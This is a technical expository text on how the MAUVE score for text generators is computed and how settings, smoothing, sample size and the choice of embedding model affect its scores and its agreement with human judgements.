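The formula for the MAUVE score takes two histograms as input, so researchers must first convert their two sets of text into histograms. Most do this with the Python package mauve-text, from MAUVE's inventors. Changing the package's settings can shift a score by more than the difference between two good generators' scores.

### From texts to histograms

The user supplies the texts, usually about 5,000 human and 5,000 generated. If the generator continued a human-written opening, the opening stays in the text. The program splits each text into tokens and drops everything after the 1,024th.

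It then runs every text through the embedding model, which is GPT-2 Large by default. The model computes an internal state at every token, a list of more than a thousand numbers. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the state at the final token depends on the whole text, and the package uses that state as the embedding. This is the last-token embedding. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the states over all tokens. If h_t is the state at token t and the text has L tokens, the two are

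$$\varphi_{\text{last}}(x) = h_L, \qquad \varphi_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

The two methods miss different kinds of differences between texts. When a text is longer than the limit, the "final" token is the last one before the cut.

Next, the program pools the human and generated embeddings, scales them to the same length, and reduces the number of dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the program keeps as many as needed to account for 90% of the variance. This makes clustering faster, but PCA doesn't take into account which texts are human, so the program could drop a direction in which human and generated texts differ consistently but only slightly.

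The program clusters the embeddings with k-means, which places k centres among them, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so the program runs k-means from five different random starts and keeps the tightest clustering. It clusters both collections together so that human and generated texts share the same set of clusters.

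The program then counts the human and generated texts in each cluster. If a cluster contains 14 of the 5,000 human texts and 6 of the 5,000 generated ones, its shares are 0.28% in P and 0.12% in Q. The program computes the divergence curve at 25 points, then the area under it. The table gives the defaults in the package's documentation, MAUVE's *Detailed API*.

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Embedding model | GPT-2 Large |
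| Maximum text length | 1,024 tokens |
| Variance kept by PCA | 90% |
| Number of clusters k | a tenth of the number of texts per collection |
| k-means | 5 restarts, at most 500 iterations each |
| Points on the curve | 25 |
| Scaling constant c | 5 |
| Random seed | 25 |

This table leaves out two common recommendations, 5,000 texts and several random seeds, because the program doesn't enforce them. It accepts any number of texts and runs with a single seed. The demonstration on the package's older page, PyPI's *Implementation of the MAUVE to evaluate text generation*, uses 100 product reviews from each side to save time and gets a score of 0.9917. That score is based on only ten clusters, and the same page recommends at least a few thousand texts. The five restarts don't replace five seeds, because the program keeps only the best restart and reports no spread.

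### Empty clusters

A cluster with a true share of 0.02% gets one text on average in a sample of 5,000, but it has a 37% chance of getting none. The histogram then gives the cluster zero probability, although its true probability is positive. The total probability of the clusters missed in this way is called the missing mass, and it makes the generator appear to omit something it actually produces.

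The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every count, whether or not the cluster is empty, and rescale. In their 2023 paper, Pillutla and colleagues add one half, which is known as Krichevsky-Trofimov smoothing. A cluster with n_l of the n human texts gets the share

$$\hat P_l = \frac{n_l + 1/2}{n + k/2}$$

With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, adding one half to each cluster's count gives an empty cluster a share of about 0.01% and leaves a cluster with ten texts at 0.2%. They tested several such smoothing rules on artificial distributions whose true divergence they knew. Smoothing reduced the error most when there were nearly as many clusters as texts. No rule was best in every case, but they suggest adding one half as a rule of thumb.

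Their results for GPT-2 on web text show how common empty clusters are. The percentages in the table are out of 1,000 cluster counts, 500 for each collection.

| Generator | Score without smoothing | Score with smoothing | Empty clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, ancestral | 0.589 | 0.655 | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 Small, nucleus | 0.878 | 0.906 | 3.6% |
| GPT-2 Small, greedy | 0.008 | 0.019 | 37.3% |
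| GPT-2 Medium, ancestral | 0.373 | 0.446 | 7.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, ancestral | 0.882 | 0.908 | 2.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus | 0.940 | 0.955 | 2.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, greedy | 0.016 | 0.033 | 28.8% |

Most sampling settings leave between 2% and 5% of the counts at zero, though GPT-2 Medium with ancestral sampling is an exception. Greedy decoding leaves about 30% at zero. These percentages understate the separation between human and generated text because they cannot exceed 50%. Every cluster contains at least one text, so at most one of its two counts can be zero. For GPT-2 Small with greedy decoding, 373 of the 500 clusters (about 75%) contain only human or only generated text.

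Smoothing raises every score because it pulls both histograms towards equal shares in every cluster, and so towards each other. It doesn't change the ranking of the twelve generators. It also raises the bottom of the scale. If the two collections occupy different halves of the clusters, the score is about 0.012 with smoothing and 0.004 without.

A published score can be smoothed or unsmoothed. The 2023 paper treats the smoothed version as its default, but the program returns the unsmoothed score under the more obvious name, `mauve`, and the smoothed one as `mauve_star`, according to a later version of the package's instructions reproduced on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Franca and Tong report a score of 0.004 for their repeating word list, which is lower than smoothing would allow, so they evidently used the unsmoothed score.

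### What limits the number of clusters

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The counts come from a limited sample, and the clusters blur together texts that differ. Pillutla and colleagues bound the combined error for the frontier integral (FI), the summary that averages the two soft errors over all mixtures:

$$\text{average error} \;\le\; C \cdot \big(\, \log n \cdot \sqrt{k/n} \;+\; \log n \cdot k/n \;+\; 1/k \,\big)$$

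Here n is the number of texts in each collection and C is a constant.

The term √(k/n) comes from counting noise. The estimated share of a cluster with true share P_l is typically off by about √(P_l/n), and the sum of these errors over k clusters is at most √(k/n). When a share is close to zero, even a small error in it can cause a large error in the divergence, because the logarithm is very steep there. The proof therefore treats clusters with and without sampled texts separately. A cluster with at least one text has an estimated share of at least 1/n, which limits the steepness to about log n. Clusters with no texts contribute to the missing mass, which gives the term k/n.

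Both of these terms favour fewer clusters. The last one, 1/k, favours more, because it measures the detail lost by grouping texts into clusters. For the frontier integral, an ideal division into 500 groups would introduce an error of at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the ideal division groups texts by the ratio P(x)/Q(x), which is unknown, whereas k-means groups them by their embeddings. If the embedding model puts human and generated texts of some kind in the same place, adding clusters may help very little, so the 1/k term is not guaranteed to hold for k-means.

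The bound is smallest when k grows in proportion to the cube root of n, which is about 17 for 5,000 texts. The constants could change that figure a good deal, but the usual 500 is still far higher. More importantly, setting k = n/10 fixes the ratio k/n at 0.1, so the first two terms don't shrink as the samples grow, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the default procedure converges on the true value.

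Pillutla and colleagues defend large k with a tighter version of the bound, which depends on how unequal the clusters are. If the share of the l-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/l², for example, the noise grows with the logarithm of k rather than its square root. But the largest cluster would then hold about 61% of the texts, which is unlikely with k-means and 500 clusters, so this is a weak defence of the default. A better argument is that, in practice, the rankings change little with k as long as there are enough texts.

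### Why small samples score higher

The package's instructions warn that small samples are "biased towards optimism", meaning that the score tends to fall as the number of texts rises. Counting noise makes two collections look more different, so one might at first expect small samples to lower the score.

Suppose both collections are human text from the same source. Their true histograms are identical, so the divergence should be 0 and the score 1, but the sampled counts still differ by chance. A divergence can't be negative, so these differences can only raise the estimate. With k clusters and n texts on each side, the estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence averages roughly k/(4n). The same bias exists when P and Q differ. For fixed clusters, the divergence is a convex function of the two histograms, so the average estimate is at least as large as the true value.

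With k = n/10 clusters, the expected divergence between two human samples is about 0.025, which gives a MAUVE score of roughly 0.97. A perfect generator would score about the same. GPT-2 XL with nucleus sampling scores 0.940 without smoothing, so sampling noise in the cluster counts probably explains a good part of its distance from 1. Too many clusters make the noise much worse. With 1,000 texts and 500 clusters, two samples of human text would score only about 0.5.

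If the number of clusters, k, is fixed, a smaller sample gives a lower score. By default, however, k grows with the sample size, n. The program makes 13 clusters from 128 texts and 102 from 1,024. The ratio k/n and the noise are nearly the same in both cases, but 13 clusters hide far more of the difference between generated and human text than 102 do.

Merging clusters never increases the divergence and can reduce it to zero. Suppose people write four kinds of text equally often, so P = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), while the model generates them with frequencies Q = (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). With four clusters, the score is about 0.88. If a coarser clustering merges the first kind with the second and the third with the fourth, both histograms become (0.5, 0.5) and the score is 1.

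Franca and Tong measured the effect on trained generators, mostly diffusion language models, using 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 texts per side and five random subsets at each size. Every generator scored higher at 128 texts than at 1,024. On OpenWebText, the best and worst generators' scores differed by 0.36 at 128 texts and by 0.62 at 1,024, so small samples also make generators look more alike.

The rankings also changed with sample size. On OpenWebText, the Spearman correlation between the rankings at 128 and 1,024 texts was 0.81, and the diffusion model Duo fell from 4th to 8th place. At 1,024 texts, Duo scored 0.609 and the model just ahead of it scored 0.780, apparently a real difference that the 13 clusters used at 128 texts were too few to show clearly. Franca and Tong present Duo's fall as an example of closely scored models swapping places, but the scores were close only at 128 texts,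 if at all.

On LM1B, the set of shuffled news sentences, the correlations never fell below 0.98. Franca and Tong attribute this to the narrower range of text in that corpus. The spread of the scores is a simpler explanation and may be enough. At 1,024 texts, the LM1B scores range from 0.786 to 0.007, with wide gaps between the leading models, so only a large error would reorder them.

*SOL*, which proposes a rival measure, varied the number of texts (n) and clusters (k) for a single diffusion model and dataset. With k = n/10, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts, as the error bound would suggest. As n grows, the noise stays the same but the blur keeps shrinking, so the score drifts down for as long as finer clusters reveal new differences.

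Above 5,000 texts, the effect of adding more texts on the score can reverse. K-means compares every text with every centre, so with k = n/10 the running time grows with the square of k. The package's instructions therefore suggest stopping at 500 clusters for larger collections. With k fixed at 500, adding texts reduces the noise but not the blur, so the score should rise slightly.

### Estimating without clusters

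Clustering is one way to estimate how much more likely a text is under P than under Q. Pillutla and colleagues tried several others on web text generated by GPT-2.

The nearest-neighbour method estimates the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for a text x by counting the human texts among those closest to x in the embedding space. If 7 of the 10 nearest texts are human and the collections are of equal size, the estimate is 7/3. Averaging a function of these ratios over all texts gives each point on the curve. Kernel density estimation is a variant that replaces the count with a sum that gives closer texts more weight.

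Neighbours are informative only if they are close, and in a space with a thousand dimensions nearly all points are far apart. The method therefore needs PCA to reduce the embeddings to fewer than 50 dimensions. With more than 100 dimensions, the estimated errors stopped rising and falling with λ as they should, which makes the area under the curve hard to compute. Five or ten dimensions were enough to recover most of the known trends.

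The classifier method trains a model on part of the texts to distinguish human from generated text, then applies it to the rest. If the classifier gives a text a 70% chance of being human, the estimated ratio is again 7/3. The Gaussian method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each collection, as FID does for images, and computes the curve between the two by numerical integration. It has no theoretical guarantee, and it too needs very few dimensions, since its performance dropped sharply at 100 dimensions.

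With well-chosen settings, the rankings from all of these methods had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 to 1.0 with the default. However, the classifier failed to show that GPT-2 Small, oddly, writes better text than GPT-2 Medium under ancestral sampling. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and p = 0.95 tied under both the classifier and the nearest-neighbour method, whereas clustering ranked 0.95 higher. Pillutla and colleagues recommend clustering because it needs little computation and is less sensitive to its main setting. They used a different scaling constant for each method (10 for nearest neighbours, 2.5 for the classifier and 1 for the Gaussians), so scores are not comparable across methods.

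It is also possible to do without embeddings. A generator gives every text an exact probability Q(x), and if P(x) were known too, the soft Type II error would be a simple average over human texts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P'(x_i)}{\lambda P'(x_i) + (1-\lambda)\,Q(x_i)}$$

Because P is unknown, Pillutla and colleagues substituted the probabilities of GPT-2 XL, P′. This direct estimate failed, as its ranking had a correlation of only 0.43 with the default method's. It also ranked ancestral sampling above nucleus sampling, the opposite of what human readers prefer.

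The failure on decoding methods follows almost directly from the setup. For GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling, Q and P′ are the same distribution, so every logarithm is zero and the generator gets a perfect score by definition. Nucleus sampling, by contrast, truncates the distribution, so Q(x) is zero for nearly every long human text and the Type II error is close to its maximum, however good the generated text is. With embeddings, text that is close to a human text but not identical to it also raises the generator's score.

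### Reporting a score

A single MAUVE score means little by itself, because it depends on n, k, c, smoothing, text length and the embedding model. The package's instructions recommend using MAUVE only to compare generators under identical settings, and even then a ranking from a few hundred texts is provisional. The instructions also say that relative trends stay the same when the settings change, which is too optimistic given what happened to Duo.

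Every generator in a comparison should have the same number of texts, preferably several thousand, and the human collection should be that size too. Papers should report n, k and whether they used smoothing along with the score. It also helps to score a separate human sample of the same size against the first. This human-human baseline shows what a perfect generator would get.

The texts must also have the same maximum length. For GPT-2 on web text, the score falls steadily as the generated texts get longer, so a generator that writes 256 tokens has an advantage over one that writes 1,024. Published limits vary. Franca and Tong cut every text at 512 tokens, half the package's default.

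Finally, a score should be reported with its standard deviation over repeated runs. In the experiments of Pillutla and colleagues, the standard deviation over five runs was between 0.002 and 0.005 for nucleus sampling and up to 0.018 for ancestral sampling. Differences smaller than this are not evidence that one method is better. With GPT-2 Large, for example, nucleus sampling scored 0.952 (standard deviation 0.003) and the best setting of a rival method, locally typical sampling, scored 0.950 (standard deviation 0.005), so these runs don't show which is better.

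Repeating k-means with new seeds measures part of this spread with the least computation, since it reuses the same embeddings, but it captures only the randomness of the clustering. Generating new texts with new seeds also captures the randomness of the generator, which matters more if the claim is about the generator and not about one batch of its output. Raising the scaling constant c doesn't help tell close scores apart, because it increases the standard deviation as well as the gap between them.

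## Agreement with human judgement and the part that produces it

The main argument for using MAUVE is that it ranks generators in nearly the same order as people do. Most of the evidence comes from one human study, which Pillutla and colleagues published with the measure in 2021.

### The 2021 study

Crowd-workers read two continuations of the same web page and rated on a five-point scale which was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. The continuations came from nine sources: a human writer and eight generators (the four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral and with nucleus sampling). In total, 214 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave 3,240 ratings, 90 for each of the 36 pairs of sources. They earned $0.40 per comparison, based on a wage of $16 an hour. That allows a minute and a half per comparison, roughly enough time to read both texts once if each is the maximum 256 tokens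 (about 190 words).

A Bradley-Terry model turns such pairwise choices into a ranking. It gives each source i a score w_i and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one source to the other:

$$\Pr(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i - w_j)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split, and a gap of 1.1 means that people prefer i about 75% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The fit uses all 36 pairs at once, so beating a strong opponent raises a source's score more than beating a weak one.

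The table lists the eight generators in order of how human-like the workers judged them, next to their smoothed MAUVE scores from the 2023 paper by Pillutla and colleagues. The workers' scores are evidently on a stretched scale, since a gap of 32 in the formula would mean that nobody ever preferred the best generator to the human writer. The stretching doesn't affect the ranking.

| Source | Workers' score | MAUVE score (standard deviation) | MAUVE rank |
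|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 47.3 | – | – |
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus | 15.7 | 0.955 (0.004) | 1 |
| GPT-2 Large, nucleus | 12.6 | 0.952 (0.002) | 2 |
| GPT-2 XL, ancestral | 9.0 | 0.908 (0.005) | 4 |
| GPT-2 Medium, nucleus | −3.4 | 0.936 (0.004) | 3 |
| GPT-2 Large, ancestral | −6.9 | 0.878 (0.008) | 6 |
| GPT-2 Small, nucleus | −15.8 | 0.906 (0.005) | 5 |
| GPT-2 Small, ancestral | −27.5 | 0.655 (0.018) | 7 |
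| GPT-2 Medium, ancestral | −30.8 | 0.446 (0.010) | 8 |

In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues reported Spearman correlations between MAUVE and human judgements of 0.952 for how human-like the text was, 0.810 for how interesting and 0.857 for how sensible. The first correlation is below 1 because MAUVE and the human judges ranked two pairs of adjacent systems in opposite orders. In both pairs, MAUVE ranked a smaller model with nucleus sampling above a larger one with ancestral sampling, while people ranked the larger one higher.

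The 2023 paper reports lower, worst-case correlations for the same study (0.857, 0.714 and 0.762). Pillutla and colleagues moved each generator's score up or down by one standard deviation, in whichever combination agreed least with the workers. For human-likeness, this swaps two more pairs of generators, whose MAUVE scores were already nearly equal (0.955 and 0.952, and 0.908 and 0.906). Generative perplexity, measured as the gap from the human value, has correlations of 0.810, 0.643 and 0.738.

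Rank correlations also don't show how unevenly MAUVE scores are spaced. On the workers' scale, human text is as far above the best generator as that generator is above GPT-2 Small with nucleus sampling. The two generators differ by 0.049 in MAUVE, and the best one is at most 0.045 below a perfect score. A small difference in MAUVE near the top can therefore correspond to a large difference to readers.

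### What eight old generators can establish

The study doesn't show convincingly that MAUVE beats generative perplexity. With only eight generators, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.99 for MAUVE's correlation of 0.952, and about 0.25 to 0.96 for generative perplexity's 0.810. Even these wide intervals depend on the eight being a random sample of generators, but they are four sizes of one 2019 model, each with two decoding methods.

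The generators can be ranked without looking at their text, from the largest model to the smallest, with nucleus sampling before ancestral sampling within each size. This ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the workers' ranking for human-likeness. MAUVE does only somewhat better, partly because it correctly ranks GPT-2 Medium below GPT-2 Small under ancestral sampling, which their sizes would not suggest. Any measure that reflects the well-known advantages of larger models and nucleus sampling will already correlate highly with the workers' ranking.

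The workers also judged shorter texts than those used for the MAUVE scores, up to 256 tokens instead of up to 1,024. The models have more room to become incoherent in the longer texts.

Pillutla and colleagues also ran a test without human raters. For each generator, they trained a classifier to tell its text from human text. The classifiers' accuracy correlated with MAUVE at 0.956 for news and 0.905 for stories, compared with 0.468 and 0.690 for generative perplexity. For stories, however, the classifiers used the internal states of GPT-2 Large, which also supplies MAUVE's embeddings, so their accuracy and MAUVE were likely to agree.

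More recent human ratings are less favourable to MAUVE. In a study by Franca and Tong, nine people compared 35-word openings from twelve trained generators, eleven of them diffusion models. In the published figures, MAUVE has a correlation of about 0.39 with the human ratings and generative perplexity about 0.66, the reverse of the 2021 result. Neither number is reliable with only 300 comparisons, and 35 words are too few to show most of the faults of a long text. Still, there is no good evidence that MAUVE's agreement with people carries over from GPT-2 to current generators.

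### Contrastive search

Su and Xu found in 2022 that people preferred text generated by contrastive search, a decoding method, to text from nucleus sampling, although contrastive search had a lower MAUVE score. At each step, contrastive search takes a handful of the model's most likely tokens and picks the one that best balances high probability with low similarity to the text so far.

Pillutla and colleagues reply that contrastive search writes good text but lacks diversity. It always chooses from fewer than ten tokens and uses no randomness, so it can miss the occasional surprising word a person would use. They attribute the low score to a large Type II error. They recommend MAUVE only when the aim is to match both the quality and the diversity of human text.

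This explanation is plausible because top-k sampling with k = 10 already excludes about 18% of the tokens that human writers chose, and contrastive search is stricter. But it is inferred from how the method works, and the divergence curve could test it. If the explanation is right, contrastive search should show a small Type I error and a large Type II error.

Studies of this kind are also limited in what they can prove, because people who rate one pair of texts at a time can't see a lack of variety across the collection. Their ratings reflect the Type I error almost exclusively, while MAUVE counts both errors equally. In the 2021 study, both errors probably fell as the models got larger, so MAUVE could agree with the ratings even though it measures an error they mostly miss. When a method lowers one error and raises the other, MAUVE scores should differ from the human ratings, and that difference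 alone doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

### Clusters or embeddings

MAUVE differs from older measures in several ways, so its agreement with people could come from the divergence frontier, the clustering or the embedding model. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, tried to separate the effects of these components. They reused the 2021 study's human scores and its eight combinations of model and decoding method, and computed five divergences: KL in each direction, the exponential of KL(P‖Q), the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and one minus the area that MAUVE uses.

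They estimated each divergence in two ways. One clustered the texts' embeddings, much as MAUVE does, using GPT-2 XL and 500 clusters. The other worked directly on the words, using 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it. They fitted one model to the human texts and another to the generated texts, then compared the two models' probabilities.

All five divergences agreed better with human judgements when they used clusters. Among the cluster versions, KL(Q‖P) and the Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly better than MAUVE's area under the curve. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that MAUVE was "right for the wrong reasons" because its success came from the clusters and its new divergence was unnecessary.

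They also denied that the cluster version approximates the divergence between the two distributions of texts. If P_c and Q_c are the shares of the clusters, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathrm{KL}(P_c \,\|\, Q_c) + \sum_c P_c(c)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

The sum on the right measures how human and generated texts differ within each cluster. MAUVE drops it, so the cluster version can be much smaller than the full divergence. In a direct check on generated texts, the 5-gram probabilities correlated positively with the generator's true probabilities, while the cluster shares correlated negatively with them.

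Pillutla and colleagues answered in 2023 that clustering can't be the reason either. Their estimates from nearest neighbours, a classifier and fitted Gaussians use embeddings but no clusters, and with well-chosen settings all of them matched the default, with a worst-case correlation of at least 0.857 with the workers' human-likeness ranking. The estimate from model probabilities, which uses no embeddings, reached only 0.371, so they attribute the agreement to the embedding.

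The reply is convincing on clusters, even though the "well-chosen settings" are those that worked best on these same generators. The experiment by Pimentel and colleagues could not separate the effect of clusters from that of embeddings, because every version with clusters used an embedding model and no version without clusters did. The two sides are also closer than the argument suggests, since Pimentel and colleagues credit clusters of embeddings and both sides agree that the divergence itself contributes little. Pimentel and colleagues also suggest that embeddings may suit strong generators because embeddings ignore surface features of the text.

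### Changing the embedding

If MAUVE's agreement with human judgement comes mostly from the embedding, changing the embedding should change that agreement. Pillutla and colleagues tested this on GPT-2's web text. When they used RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words from the context on both sides, the rankings had a correlation of 0.962 with those from default MAUVE. They also tried much simpler embeddings. The table gives the correlation with default MAUVE, followed by worst-case correlations with the human ratings.

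| Embedding | Default MAUVE | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.00 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.993 | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| N-gram kernel | 0.727 | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| Subsequence kernel | 0.783 | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

GloVe is older than today's language models and gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the context. A text's embedding is the average over its words. GloVe does at least as well as GPT-2 Large here, although it can't detect word order. Shuffling the words of every generated text lowers the score with GPT-2 embeddings but leaves it unchanged with GloVe, because the averages stay the same.

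GloVe ignores word order, which any sensible measure of writing quality should consider, so its success probably reflects which eight generators the human study compared. Ancestral sampling picks more rare words than nucleus sampling does, and smaller models probably choose words less well than larger ones. A measure can detect both differences from vocabulary alone. None of the eight generators picks the right words but puts them in the wrong order.

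The two kernels compare texts as strings, without a learned embedding. The N-gram kernel divides the number of three-token sequences that two texts share by the number that appear in either. The subsequence kernel counts shared sequences of five tokens, allowing gaps between the tokens but giving less weight to matches with longer gaps. Both kernels agreed poorly with human judgements, even though Pillutla and colleagues chose the settings that agreed best.

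They conclude that raw strings contain too little information. That is probably right, but the test put the kernels at a disadvantage. To save computing time, they ran the N-gram kernel on 800 texts and the subsequence kernel on 200, compared with 5,000 for the other embeddings. Smaller samples make scores noisier, and noise directly lowers worst-case correlations. Running GPT-2 embeddings on 200 texts would have shown how much of the failure was due to sample size.

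Changing the embedding model has a much larger effect on scores for text with deliberate errors. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced ten tokens at the start of each of 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones. The score fell from 0.961 to 0.949 with GPT-2 embeddings, and from 0.969 to 0.037 with RoBERTa embeddings. ELECTRA, which is trained to detect words that another model has replaced, gave results similar to RoBERTa's. These tests involved no human ratings, but they show that two embedding models can produce closely matching results on GPT-2's output and still give very different scores to text with the same fault.

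### Changing the distance

The choice of divergence hardly matters when the embedding and clusters are fixed. Pillutla and colleagues compared MAUVE with the frontier integral, the midpoint summary, and versions based on the χ² divergence, total variation distance and squared Hellinger distance. All correlated with the default MAUVE at 0.99 or higher. Their worst-case correlations with human-likeness were the same as MAUVE's, 0.857, except for the frontier integral, which reached 0.929. The frontier integral clearly ranked GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling above GPT-2 Small with nucleus sampling, as the workers did, while the other measures scored the two within a standard deviation of each other.

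Optimal transport treats each collection of texts as a pile of earth in the embedding space and finds the way to move one pile onto the other that minimizes the average squared distance moved. Unlike an f-divergence, it depends on how far apart texts are, so it can distinguish bad text from far worse text. The table shows the main variants. FID's Fréchet distance is one of these measures because it is the same minimum, computed between two Gaussians fitted to the embeddings.

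| Measure | Default MAUVE | Human-like (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport cost between individual texts | 0.954 | 0.810 |
| Transport cost between clusters | 0.980 | 0.810 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.997 | 0.857 |
| Default MAUVE | 1.000 | 0.857 |

The correlations are again high, but the transport cost between individual texts ranked GPT-2 Medium below GPT-2 Small under nucleus sampling, whereas the workers preferred Medium. Both this cost and the Fréchet distance were also smaller for longer generated texts, even though generated text usually gets worse as it goes on. Computing the transport cost between clusters fixed the problem with length. Pillutla and colleagues suspect that clustering makes the estimate more stable, so clusters may be useful after all, at least for distances of this kind.

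The embedding matters more than the choice among reasonable distances, but some distances give misleading results even with a good embedding. Image researchers often use a version of precision and recall based on nearest neighbours. This method draws a ball around each real item, reaching to, say, that item's fifth-nearest real neighbour, and precision is the share of generated items that land in at least one ball. When Pillutla and colleagues applied it to web text, precision fell as the models got larger, which would mean that smaller models write more human-like text. Precision was also highest for ancestral sampling, although they expected it to be highest for nucleus sampling. Varying the number of neighbours between 1 and 25 did not change these trends.

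### Four distances and five embedding models

Franca and Tong tested every combination of four distances and five embedding models in one experiment. They used the twelve trained generators and four untrained samplers from their OpenWebText benchmark, comparing 1,024 texts from each with 1,024 human texts.

The distances were MAUVE, the Fréchet distance, the energy distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The energy distance compares the average distance between human and generated texts with the average distances within each collection. MMD makes a similar comparison using a similarity score that falls as texts get further apart. The embedding models were GPT-2 Large, BERT, RoBERTa, MPNet and E5. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, while the versions of MPNet and E5 used here learned to place texts with related meanings close together.

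Before computing any distance, Franca and Tong cut the texts at 512 tokens, scaled the embeddings to equal length, and used PCA to reduce them to 128 dimensions with equal variance in the human text. These steps were the same for every embedding model, but each model kept its own tokenizer and its usual way of getting one vector per text, so changing the model changed those too.

With the embedding model fixed, the four distances ranked the generators almost identically. The correlations between pairs of distances ranged from 0.922 to 0.997 and averaged 0.970. Changing the embedding model moved several trained generators many places in the ranking. The diffusion model ELF-M, for example, went from second to ninth.

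Two rankings can be highly correlated even when one generator's position changes a lot. If ELF-M fell from second to ninth and the other fifteen generators kept their order, the correlation between the two rankings would still be about 0.92, barely below the range for different distances.

The four untrained samplers push all of these correlations up. If they always come last, two unrelated rankings of the twelve trained generators would still have an average correlation of about 0.57 over all sixteen. On the same assumption, the 0.970 correlation corresponds to at least 0.93 among the trained generators, so the distances still agree when the samplers are excluded. Franca and Tong warn about this effect elsewhere in their paper. Without the samplers, the correlation between generative perplexity and one AI judge's ratings rises from 0.46 to 0.90.

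Their main benchmark also suggests that fixing the embedding model makes distances agree only when the texts and embeddings get the same treatment. It includes both MAUVE and a Fréchet distance, each using GPT-2 Large, but without the shared preparation. The published scores give a correlation between the two of only about 0.77 over the sixteen generators and about 0.48 over the twelve trained ones. ELF-M, for example, is fourth by MAUVE and eighth by the Fréchet distance. Part of the reason is that six trained generators have Fréchet distances between 368.8 and 372.2, so their order could easily be chance. The two measures also used different text lengths, 512 tokens for MAUVE and apparently 1,024 for the Fréchet distance.

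### Why the embedding seemed not to matter in 2021

Pillutla and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.993 between MAUVE scores computed with GPT-2 and RoBERTa embeddings, and described the measure as robust to the choice of embedding model. With twelve generators, swapping two neighbours in the ranking would give a correlation of 0.993. This finding seems to contradict the results of Franca and Tong, but the two papers compared very different sets of generators.

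The 2021 comparison covered all model sizes and decoding methods, including greedy decoding, which the human study had left out. Greedy text is so repetitive that any usable embedding model will separate it from human writing. Its MAUVE scores were all below 0.02, while the other generators all scored 0.37 or more. If two rankings of twelve generators both put the four greedy ones at the bottom, they would have a correlation of about 0.67 on average, even if their rankings of the other eight were unrelated.

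The diffusion models' scores are closer together. In Franca and Tong's main benchmark, the generators in second to seventh place have MAUVE scores from 0.896 to 0.780, so a modest change in score can move one of them several places. Closeness doesn't explain every change in rank, though, because ELF-M (0.862) would have to fall below 0.6 on those scores to reach ninth place.

The remaining difference is probably in the kinds of faults. The GPT-2 generators are versions of one model and mostly differ in how far they depart from human text in a few familiar ways. Two embedding models can weight those faults differently and still give the same ranking, because a generator that is worse in one respect tends to be worse in the others. Generators with different designs have different faults. For example, CoBit-M's texts overlap heavily with each other, while ELF-M's look realistic but cover less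 of the variety of human writing, according to a compression-based measure that uses no embedding model. The ranking of two such generators depends on which fault is treated as worse, and the embedding model determines this implicitly.

Signs of this also appeared in the GPT-2 experiments wherever the generators were close. Pillutla and colleagues report that RoBERTa and GPT-2 embeddings disagreed about the best nucleus setting for GPT-2 Large, and that RoBERTa embeddings failed to rank the models by size under ancestral sampling. On news articles, MAUVE scores based on embeddings from Grover, itself one of the generators under test, had a correlation of 0.971 with those based on GPT-2 embeddings but ranked GPT-2 Large above GPT-2 XL. Anyone who uses MAUVE to choose between two good generators is making a similarly close comparison, and a different embedding model may well reverse the result.

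## Differences the embedding model hides

MAUVE compares how often human and generated texts fall into each cluster and misses any differences within clusters. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to samples from two distributions can't increase the divergence between them, so clustering can make human and generated text look more alike but not more different.

The inequality carries over to the score. If P_c and Q_c are the cluster shares, then mixing them with weight λ gives exactly the cluster shares of the mixture R_λ. Therefore

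$$\mathrm{KL}(P_c \,\|\, R_{\lambda,c}) \le \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q_c \,\|\, R_{\lambda,c}) \le \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)$$

Both soft errors shrink or stay the same at every λ, so no point on the curve can move down or to the left, and the area under the curve can't fall. With unlimited data, the score is therefore at or above its true value, meaning the value that the formula would give for the two distributions of whole texts. (With a few thousand texts, counting noise pulls the score the other way.)

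The true value would be useless, however, because it would barely distinguish generators that use nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling can reproduce almost no human text of a thousand tokens, so P and Q barely overlap as distributions over whole texts, and every generator that uses it would score close to the minimum of 0.004. MAUVE therefore has to hide most differences to rank generators. This would do little harm if it hid them equally for all generators, but it biases the scores by hiding more of them for some generators than for others.

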